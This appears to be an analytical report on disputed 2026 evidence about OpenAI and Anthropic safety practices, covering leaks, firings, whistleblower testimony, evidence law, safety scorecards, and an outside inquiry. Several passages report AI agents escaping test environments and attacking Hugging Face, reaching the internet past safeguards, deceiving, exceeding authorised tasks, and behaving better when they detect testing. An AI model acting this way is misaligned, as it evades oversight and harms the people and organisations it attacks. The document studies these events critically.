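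## What do the unresolved disputes of 2026 support so far?

Several disputes from the autumn of 2026 are still open, mostly because the companies hold the records that would settle them. Without measured probabilities, comparing each side's exact claims is more useful than calculating. The accounts often contradict each other less than they appear to in the headlines.

### The emailed security warnings

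On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The reporters had viewed emails in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's version of the story, executives answered that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

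The emails are strong evidence that the employees gave the warning. It is less clear whether the reporters read the executives' answer or only heard about it, and the claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. The headline that OpenAI "ignored" the two employees is slightly wrong if executives replied, since the complaint is that they put the release date first.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the story, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers find. He also admitted that OpenAI needed to improve faster. In this reply, he did not deny that the employees sent the emails or that executives gave the answer described. If OpenAI had added safeguards because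 of the emails, Pusateri would have had good reason to mention it, though he may have been reluctant to describe the company's monitoring in public.

The two sides do contradict each other on how OpenAI treats outside researchers. The security firm Hacktron said that when it reported a way into OpenAI's systems in July, the company first objected to its methods. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, later apologised, and the company paid Hacktron $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. Patrick Wardle, who works there, said the report sat untouched until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Stuckey's apology makes Hacktron's account easier to believe, but a company can be rude to a researcher and still fix the flaw quickly. The dates on the two bug reports would show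 how soon OpenAI acted.

The best support for the employees' complaint comes from OpenAI. In the week before the Times story, the company disclosed that its newest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A later review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had little reason to invent such a failure, so readers can reasonably believe that its monitoring had serious gaps and that staff had said so in writing.

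The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They may have concerned a different model or a different test. Readers also don't know how many other warnings executives received that year, or how many they acted on. The full email thread would help, as would a dated list of changes to the monitoring system between the emails and July. An outside inquiry has already examined the intrusion itself.

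On 4 November, Reuters reported older complaints in a story that AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees had told OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its secrets fairly easily. The five said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work.

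A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that protecting the company's technology was "a responsibility we take seriously", which doesn't contradict any specific claim. OpenAI was more specific about the code, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This is compatible with what the five people said, because the shared repository can hold most of the code without holding much of the most sensitive code. A list of who could open each repository, and when, would show how exposed the secrets were.

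The Reuters story only partly confirms the Times story. Its sources feared that spies would get in, while the emails were about monitoring the company's own models. Some of the five may also have spoken to the Times. A court filing from October is more clearly independent. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They allege that he also used a staff AI tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The filing supports the complaint that employees could find sensitive information unrelated to their jobs, but the case is unproven and the documents were about travel, not code.

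### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers, published an open letter a week later. OpenAI responded on 9 October that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI did not say publicly what each researcher had done.

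The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate explanation for each researcher.

| Researcher | Explanation in the letter | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and tried to follow policies that were still taking shape | His messages to METR; dated versions of the policies |
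| Balesni | He worked with outsiders on commitments to keep models monitorable, removed sensitive details from what he shared, and checked with his managers | The material he shared; his managers' replies |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email that IT failed to remove, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes | Email logs; her requests to IT |

Some news coverage made the letter sound more accusatory than it is. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that the three had accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI. In the letter, they complain that the rules are unclear and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Balesni went further in a separate post, quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He wrote that, in his view, OpenAI had fired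 them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". That could be true even if Balesni is right about why he and his colleagues acted as they did. A researcher might tell an outside evaluator more than the company allows because he thinks safety requires it, and the company might then fire him for breaking its rules. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. This fits the company's explanation but leaves open whether he broke any rule.

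The two accounts contradict each other on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers write that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the relevant policy and its date, without revealing anything the researchers shared. If the company wrote the rule after Korbak's conversations with METR, its claim that the rules were clear would be hard to defend in his case.

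The researchers' wording deserves the same scrutiny as the company's. They write that Korbak "made every effort" to act within the policies, but they don't quite claim that he succeeded. They also say they don't believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, which they could sincerely believe and still be wrong about. Their firmest statement is that they were not the source for an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor, since a single message to a reporter could disprove it. But OpenAI's statement did not accuse them of that leak, so the denial does little to answer the charge of mishandling information.

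OpenAI's one-sentence statement about three people in such different situations is weak evidence against any one of them, though the company may have kept it short to protect the privacy of former employees or to prepare for a lawsuit. Readers can reasonably believe that OpenAI dismissed them over how they handled information, since both sides discuss little else. The public evidence does not show that any of them knowingly broke a rule, or that the company used the rules as an excuse to remove critics.

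The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with outside evaluators. In November the company announced that four research organisations would examine its safeguards on site. This is evidence that it is not ending all such work, though how much those organisations can see matters more than their number.

### The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra

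OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

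OpenAI's admission deserves a good deal of trust because the company gave up a release planned for October while its competitors kept working. The announcement also benefited OpenAI by making it look careful just after it had paused training of its most advanced models because one had reached the internet. But good publicity is a poor explanation for withholding a new model if nothing was wrong with it.

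The Journal's details don't contradict the company's account. Deception and unauthorised actions are the kind of faults that alignment tests look for, so the details are plausible. They are also vague, because "more deception" could mean a small increase in something rare or a model that lied constantly, and "more" is only meaningful in comparison with a particular earlier model.

Korbak's open letter provides some indirect evidence. He writes that he had worked on finding out why "Astra-class models" had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He mentioned this to introduce himself, not to argue about GPT-6.1, so he had little reason to slant it. But a model can be hard to monitor without being deceptive, and "Astra-class models" may include models other than GPT-6.1.

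The decision does not refute the Times story, because the emails date from months before the July attack. Executives could have hurried the tests in the spring and become more cautious after the attack.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If OpenAI ran the same alignment tests on GPT-6.1 and Astra, the results would show whether it had fixed the faults or relaxed the standard. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-6.1 would show whether the company's normal process stopped that model's release or executives intervened because of the public criticism.

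### Employees who doubt that unreleased models are safe

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes the sources as more than two dozen people "familiar with discussions" at the two companies. That is a large number for an anonymous report, but "familiar with discussions" could include people who work elsewhere, and readers can't tell how many of the sources are connected to each company.

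Staff do not all agree. According to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), some experts believe people can keep control of much more capable models, while others want to pause training new ones now. Both views are consistent with the two companies' public replies, which were that safety requirements could slow releases and that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage. A company can employ hundreds of worried people and still have a policy of releasing only what it considers safe.

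The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* is a better measure of what staff think. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed it, which makes concern about the speed of AI development hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few people. But someone could sign to slow the development of future models while believing that the current ones are safe to release. An anonymous survey of all employees about the current models would show how widespread doubts about them are.

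Outsiders would need the test results to judge whether the doubts are justified, and even the results may not be enough. One of the employees' main worries is that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly in September that models were getting better at working out when people were watching them. If he is right, a complete and accurate set of test logs could still make a model look safer than it is. Records of how the models behaved in ordinary internal work would then be more informative.

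A careful reader can therefore believe that people at both companies have serious doubts, but not that either company has concluded its models are unsafe to release. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case here in which a company said researchers' concerns had stopped a release.

### Views at Anthropic on handing decisions to AI

The next day's Axios story was about values more than tests. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that "a consensus has developed among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions but did not say how many.

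The claim got stronger towards the top of the page. "Some employees" became "a common view inside Anthropic" in the opening sentence and an "Anthropic vision" in the title shown to search engines. The evidence best supports the weakest version, a consensus among some employees, but almost any opinion meets that standard if only the employees who hold it are counted. The wording also combines a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good".

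Axios also cited a several-year-old Anthropic product slide, which came out in a lawsuit and summed up the company's hopes for the future as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide could be a joke, a rejected draft or something the founders believed, and readers can't tell which without knowing who wrote it, who it was for and what else was in the presentation.

The rest of the evidence is Dario Amodei's public remarks, which readers can check. His remark about AI systems ordering humans around was about research laboratories, where he expected AI to act as the professor and people as the students. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better.

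An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. This describes part of the company's policy but does not address the claim about employees. People could also still choose to hand over their authority to a model that never resists oversight.

Amodei himself replied later that day. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its story, which "speaks for itself", and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

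Amodei was describing his own beliefs, and Axios's anonymous sources were describing what some of his employees think, so both accounts can be right. They come closest to contradicting each other over what he has advocated. Axios reported that he had repeatedly called it preferable to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei distinguishes tasks, such as driving, from governance, such as making laws, but some decisions are hard to classify. Deciding who gets scarce medical treatment, for example, is life-critical, and it is also something governments do.

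Amodei's rivals also gain from the dispute. Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang both spoke in favour of human control, which requires nothing of them and makes a competitor look sinister. Their statements are no better evidence of what OpenAI and Meta would do than Amodei's are of what Anthropic would do. The useful records are each company's rules on which decisions its models can already make without a person's approval, and any plans to let them make more. A careful reader can believe that some people at Anthropic favour handing a good deal of authority to AI, but the public evidence does not show that this is company policy.

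### Jacob Coxon's testimony

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, is apparently the "Anthropic whistleblower" in an October video from CBS News. He resigned in September, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed with him, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026).

On 5 October he told the New York City Council that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He also thought that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

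Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Coxon directly. It chose Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, to represent it at the hearing (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The company witnesses as a group stressed their focus on safety and the benefits of their products. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei had told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He and Coxon therefore agreed in public that development was going too fast, though Amodei did not endorse Coxon's odds.

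Coxon's widely quoted statements are a forecast and a general criticism, rather than the hidden fact people usually expect a whistleblower to reveal. His resignation and his colleague's agreement are good evidence that some people at Anthropic are sincerely afraid. They are much weaker evidence of what will happen, because insiders can know a company's models well and still be poor at predicting the future of humanity.

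His description of a reckless culture is easier to test. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their companies in similar terms at the hearing, so a rumour inside Anthropic can't explain why their accounts agree. However, safety researchers at different companies often know one another and read the same arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scheduled witnesses, had left OpenAI by June 2024, so he could not describe its culture in 2026 from experience. He had also criticised OpenAI in the Times story about the emails, so readers of both stories heard from him twice.

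Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three organisations is better evidence for Coxon's criticism, because it describes specific failures that the company fixed or investigated only afterwards. But a careful company that made a mistake in its test environments could also have had three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs. A list of each time Anthropic's staff asked for a delay, and what the company decided, would be a fairer test of its culture.

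Outsiders could also hold OpenAI to a statement by its witness, Morgan Dwyer. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the risk of catastrophe, Dwyer replied that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. She said that companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. This sounds stricter than OpenAI's September paper, which called full safety cases an aspiration. If OpenAI meant Dwyer's words as a rule, it should have such a case on file for every advanced model it has begun training since.

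The hearing is unusually easy to check because BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) provides a searchable transcript of all ten hours and 106 speakers. Anyone can use it to see whether Coxon described a specific decision at Anthropic and whether Graham answered him.

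## How sure must researchers and regulators be before they act?

In the example of the three insiders, the probability that the developer had cut its tests short was 85% if the insiders were independent and 39% if all three were repeating one person. Whether a regulator should act on either figure depends on the action and how much harm it would do if the accusation were false.

### The threshold rule

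Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *F* the cost of acting on a false accusation and *M* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting does harm only if the accusation is false, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing does harm only if the accusation is true, so its average cost is *pM*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

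The law professor John Kaplan used this kind of reasoning in 1968 to work out how sure a jury should be before it convicts.

An inquiry means legal fees and staff time for a developer, while a missed fault could leave a dangerous model in use. If missing a fault is nine times as bad as opening a needless inquiry, the threshold for opening one is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of a fault. With a penalty, wrongly acting may be the worse error. If punishing an innocent developer is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one off, the threshold is a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, probability of guilt.

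Both 39% and 85% lie between these thresholds, so either would justify an inquiry but not a penalty. The regulator can start without knowing whether the insiders are independent, because it can find that out during the inquiry. Even 13%, the lowest result from the ranges in the previous example, would justify an inquiry.

The estimates of how harmful each mistake would be are guesses too, but the case for an inquiry depends on them less than the case against a penalty does. At 39%, an inquiry is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a needless inquiry (61/39). At 85%, a penalty is worthwhile if punishing an innocent developer is less than about 5.7 times as harmful as letting a guilty one off (85/15), and reasonable people could disagree about that.

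The prior probability in this example was 30%, already above the 10% threshold, so under this rule a regulator who believed both numbers should have opened an inquiry before any insider spoke. This is an argument for routine inspections. An agency that can run only a few inquiries must be more selective, because a needless one ties up staff who could have found a real fault elsewhere. That raises *F* and therefore the threshold.

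The rule is harder to apply to catastrophic risks. If an ignored fault might kill thousands of people, *M* is enormous, and the threshold for an action that would do little harm if the rumour were false drops almost to zero. A rumour is therefore roughly enough to justify a minor step, such as sending the company a written question. But withdrawing a widely used model would hurt the people who depend on it, so *F* would also be large and the threshold would be higher. Acting on every rumour would also give a developer's rivals a reason to start rumours.

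### Standards of proof

Courts also demand more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. The last column of the table uses the threshold rule in reverse to show how harmful mistakes would have to be to justify each standard.

| Standard | Typical US use | Rough probability | Costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | Missing a real case is 2.3 times as costly as acting wrongly |
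| Balance of probabilities | Most civil lawsuits | Over 50% | Both mistakes are equally costly |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | Acting wrongly is 3 times as costly |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | Acting wrongly is 9 times as costly |

Judges rarely put numbers on these standards in court. The 50% figure follows from the definition, and the others are approximate averages from a 1982 survey of US federal judges by the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff.

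By these figures, 85% would count as clear and convincing, while 39% would amount only to reasonable suspicion. But reasonable suspicion also requires specific facts. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a police officer must be able to point to such facts and cannot rely on a hunch. An insider who names the test that stopped early supplies one, but a company's bad reputation is not enough. Regulators often need even less. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law.

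The 90% threshold is stricter than the one a court would probably use for a fine under California's SB 53, and would suit a criminal charge better. The state's Attorney General would have to bring a civil case, where the default standard is the balance of probabilities. That standard gives equal weight to wrongly fining a developer and wrongly letting one off, which seems reasonable when the fine is so small compared with a large developer's revenue.

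However, no court would accept the 85% figure as it stands. Rule 702 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) requires whoever calls an expert witness to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on "sufficient facts or data", and the inputs to that calculation were invented. Courts are also reluctant to rule against someone on general statistics. If a survey showed that 60% of developers cut their tests short, that alone would not prove that a particular developer had, even though 60% is more than half.

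### How US evidence rules would treat a leak

The Federal Rules of Evidence, in effect since July 1975 (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025), determine what a judge or jury in a federal court may consider. Researchers don't have to follow them, but the reasons behind them are useful to anyone weighing a leak. None of the rules excludes a document simply because someone leaked it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court even let prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen.

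A lawyer who wants to use the test engineer's message about the unfinished biology tests in court must first authenticate it. Rule 901, as quoted in Crushendo's *FRE 901 Authentication, Identification*, requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the message is what the lawyer claims. A colleague who received it could testify, or the lawyer could match it to the copy on the company's server. The drafters' note in the U.S. Code (2011) describes authentication as part of relevance, since a message the engineer never wrote is not evidence of what the engineer thought. The standard is low because the company can still argue to the jury that the message is a forgery. A researcher who publishes a leak has no opponent there to challenge it, and so should require stronger evidence that it is authentic.

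The next obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove what it asserts. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. The rule would keep out a newspaper's account of what three unnamed insiders said, but courts can still admit several kinds of document.

A company's own statements are admissible against it, including what employees say about their work while employed there. The engineer's message would therefore probably be admitted. A company can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine its own staff, and it can call them to explain what they meant. These reasons have little to do with whether the statements are reliable. The rule covers only statements used against the company, so the company could not use its own press release to prove that it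 had finished the tests.

Courts admit routine business records because companies depend on them and so have a motive to keep them accurate. Someone who knew about the events must have made the record around the time they happened, as a regular practice. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because it was mainly useful for lawsuits, not for running trains. Similarly, a log that testers fill in every evening deserves more trust than a summary a company writes after a reporter calls.

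If a speaker cannot testify, a court may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. *Williamson v. United States* (1994) limited this rule to the damaging parts of a statement, excluding any attempt to shift blame. Readers can treat a company's admissions the same way.

Under the rule of completeness, if one side introduces part of a document, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or another document, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Since December 2023 it can do so even if the addition is hearsay (Carolina Academic Press, *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023). If the engineer wrote again at midnight to say that the tests had finished, the company could insist that the jury see both messages together. Capra and Richter (2020) explain that courts properly apply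 the rule only where the first extract creates a distorted impression and the addition is needed to correct it. The rule therefore protects against quotation out of context, but much less against a leaker who picks the worst document out of 5,000.

A rule change that took effect on 1 December 2026 could matter when insiders retract what they said. If a witness contradicts an earlier statement and the other side can cross-examine them about it, the amended rule adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) lets the jury treat the earlier statement as evidence of what happened. Previously, the jury could usually use the statement only to judge the witness's honesty, unless the witness had made it under oath. If an outside tester told a colleague in writing that a test had failed, and later testified that it had passed, the jury could now choose which account to believe.

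### When missing evidence counts against a company

An adverse inference is a conclusion that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. An early example is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stone and gave back the empty setting. The judge told the jury to assume the stone was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it.

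Courts generally hold missing evidence against a party only if it controlled the evidence, had a duty to keep it or hand it over, and has no good excuse. US federal courts have been especially cautious about lost electronic records since 2015. A judge may tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, because someone who loses emails through carelessness may also lose ones that would have helped them.

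Courts also generally refuse to infer anything damaging from a party's decision to keep its lawyers' advice confidential. But they do not let the party rely on the favourable part of that advice while hiding the rest. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review was not evidence in a trial, but a similar principle makes it fair to ask about the findings the summary left out.

Ordinary commercial secrecy meets few of these conditions. A company usually has no duty to publish its test logs and may have good reasons not to. An adverse inference would in effect require it to prove its innocence. Secrecy is also weak evidence of carelessness. If 98% of careless developers and 95% of careful ones keep their logs private, the likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so secrecy raises a 30% probability of carelessness to only 31%. If a court instead ordered developers to hand over their logs, and 30% of careless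 developers and 5% of careful ones refused, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the same probability to 72%.

OpenAI's alleged refusal to give California's investigators details of all its incidents falls between these cases. A company may lawfully challenge a subpoena that it considers too broad, so the refusal deserves only a little weight until a judge rules. If OpenAI then defied the ruling, that would deserve much more weight.

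### What a scorecard measures

Researchers who grade AI developers face a similar problem, because they must give a grade even when evidence is missing. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July.

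The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. But it also concludes that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ so much from the companies' conduct that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It can hold both positions if companies are more trustworthy when they report test results than when they make promises, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are.

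In the institute's ratings of whistleblowing policies, an unverified description can score about as well as a published policy. OpenAI publishes its policy and averaged 5.4 out of 10 for quality. Google DeepMind does not, but it described its arrangements in the institute's survey and averaged 5.6. The institute gave zero where it found no information. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the latest survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A zero may therefore mean that a company has no protection for whistleblowers or only that nobody outside has seen it.

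The Index uses leaks partly as evidence about a company's culture. It lists a 2025 leak from xAI about "Project Skippy", for which the company asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to train its chatbot, Grok. The institute considers a lack of leaks a good sign, because staff may be getting problems fixed internally, but it can also mean that employees are afraid or that no reporter is interested. The institute found no public record of leaks or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this.

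Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

### Does scoring disclosure punish candour?

What researchers and regulators can conclude from a transparency score depends on whether the scorer rewards disclosure or grades what is disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler but withholds one because OpenAI does not list its main public sources of data. A company cannot lose points this way by revealing bad news, but a high score is not evidence that its models are safe.

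The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also judge the content of companies' disclosures, so they can penalise a company for an honest answer. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It disclosed that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that it evaluate the risks earlier. Companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism. The penalty was probably small, since OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment. Reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave.

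A scorer can avoid rewarding silence by never scoring a missing answer higher than a bad one. Suppose a company earns 8 out of 10 on one question and 4 on another because it admits to a weak practice, for an average of 6. If it could skip the second question without penalty, its average would rise to 8, and it would gain by hiding the problem. If the scorer gave the missing answer a zero, its average would fall to 4, and it would do better to admit the problem. The zero is meant to encourage an answer and is not evidence about the company's practice. Where publication would be dangerous, the scorer could accept confirmation from an auditor who has seen the records in confidence.

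### The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is a collection of evidence about OpenAI compiled by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Nolan (2025) notes in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news organisations had already published much of the information, and that the sources include lawsuits, open letters and social media posts, although the collection's title suggests a cache of secret documents.

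The groups cite more than 200 sources, but that number overstates how much independent evidence they have. For example, critical remarks about Altman by Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever appear as separate items, although both come from one article in The Atlantic.

The groups also made stronger claims in their publicity. They describe the collection as "documented concerns", but in the press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), The Tech Oversight Project's director says the research shows that Altman repeatedly lied to board members. According to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025), the groups said they had received no support from OpenAI's competitors. That removes one reason for bias, but they were campaigning for changes at OpenAI and had little reason to include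 evidence in its favour.

Some of the most useful evidence in the collection comes from OpenAI's official statements. In 2019 the company promised to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would balance shareholders' interests with those of others and the public. Readers can see from these statements that the commitment had weakened, without having to trust a leaker or a campaigner. The collection gives dates and links for its quotations, so researchers can find the sources and judge each one separately.

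### Should a leak change a score?

A good leak should change a score, because ignoring it would mean grading companies only on what they choose to publish. Unlike a penalty, a score can change by degrees. Suppose a developer deserves 8 out of 10 if it finished its tests and 3 if it cut them short, as a leak alleges. Its expected score is about 6.1 if the allegation has a 39% chance of being true, and about 3.8 if the chance is 85%. These averages are useful for ranking companies, but neither describes the developer, which deserves either 8 or 3. Publishing both possible scores and the likelihood of each would be clearer.

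Leaks are also spread unevenly across companies. Nearly half of the safety cases in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's review concern OpenAI, so a scorer who deducts points for every leak is partly measuring how closely reporters watch a company. A scorer should also correct the record when an accusation fails. The Future of Life Institute did this when it noted that a judge had dismissed all three claims brought by a Google sales employee who alleged retaliation for whistleblowing.

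### How to cite a leak

A researcher who relies on a leak should give readers enough information to judge it for themselves:

- whether the researcher read the document or only a news story about it
- who authenticated it and how, and whether the company confirmed it
- who wrote it, when, and whether it was a draft
- who selected it, and from how large a collection
- what the company replied, and which facts it left undisputed
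- which of the researcher's conclusions would fail if the leak proved false or unrepresentative.

A report can cite the New York Times story of September 2026 in a few sentences: "The New York Times viewed emails in which two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring new models. The employees said that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards. OpenAI's published reply did not dispute the emails, which are not public." This is better than writing "OpenAI ignored warnings about its models."

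The longer version also needs less evidence. A researcher can be almost certain that the Times reported seeing the emails but much less sure that OpenAI ignored them. If the employees turned out to be mistaken, the first statement would do little harm, but the second would be a false accusation against the company.

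## How can outsiders get to the unpublished record?

Besides leaks, outsiders have four main routes to the records that AI developers keep private. A company can invite investigators in, an opponent can sue, an employee can report to an authority under legal protection, and a regulator or auditor can inspect.

| Route | What it can reveal | Who chooses the material | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
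| On-site inquiry | Raw logs, staff's explanations | The company, within an agreed scope | The public, after the company's redactions |
| Lawsuit | Emails, memos, sworn testimony | Opposing lawyers, within the judge's limits | The public, if the material comes up in open court |
| Protected report | Whatever one employee knows | The employee | The authority, and seldom anyone else |
| Inspection or audit | Documents, code, tests of the model | The regulator or auditor, as far as its powers go | The regulator or the company |

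### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Theirs is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

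OpenAI gave the investigators copies of its data, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

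OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The investigators also found a good way to test whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and thought. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also had a nearly complete copy of a message board that the agents had set up to talk to one another. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They could trace only three of the 15 about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger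 sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. If missing agents had written even 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have included at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. A reporter with a leaked file can rarely run this test, because it requires a fuller record to check the file against.

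### What each report added

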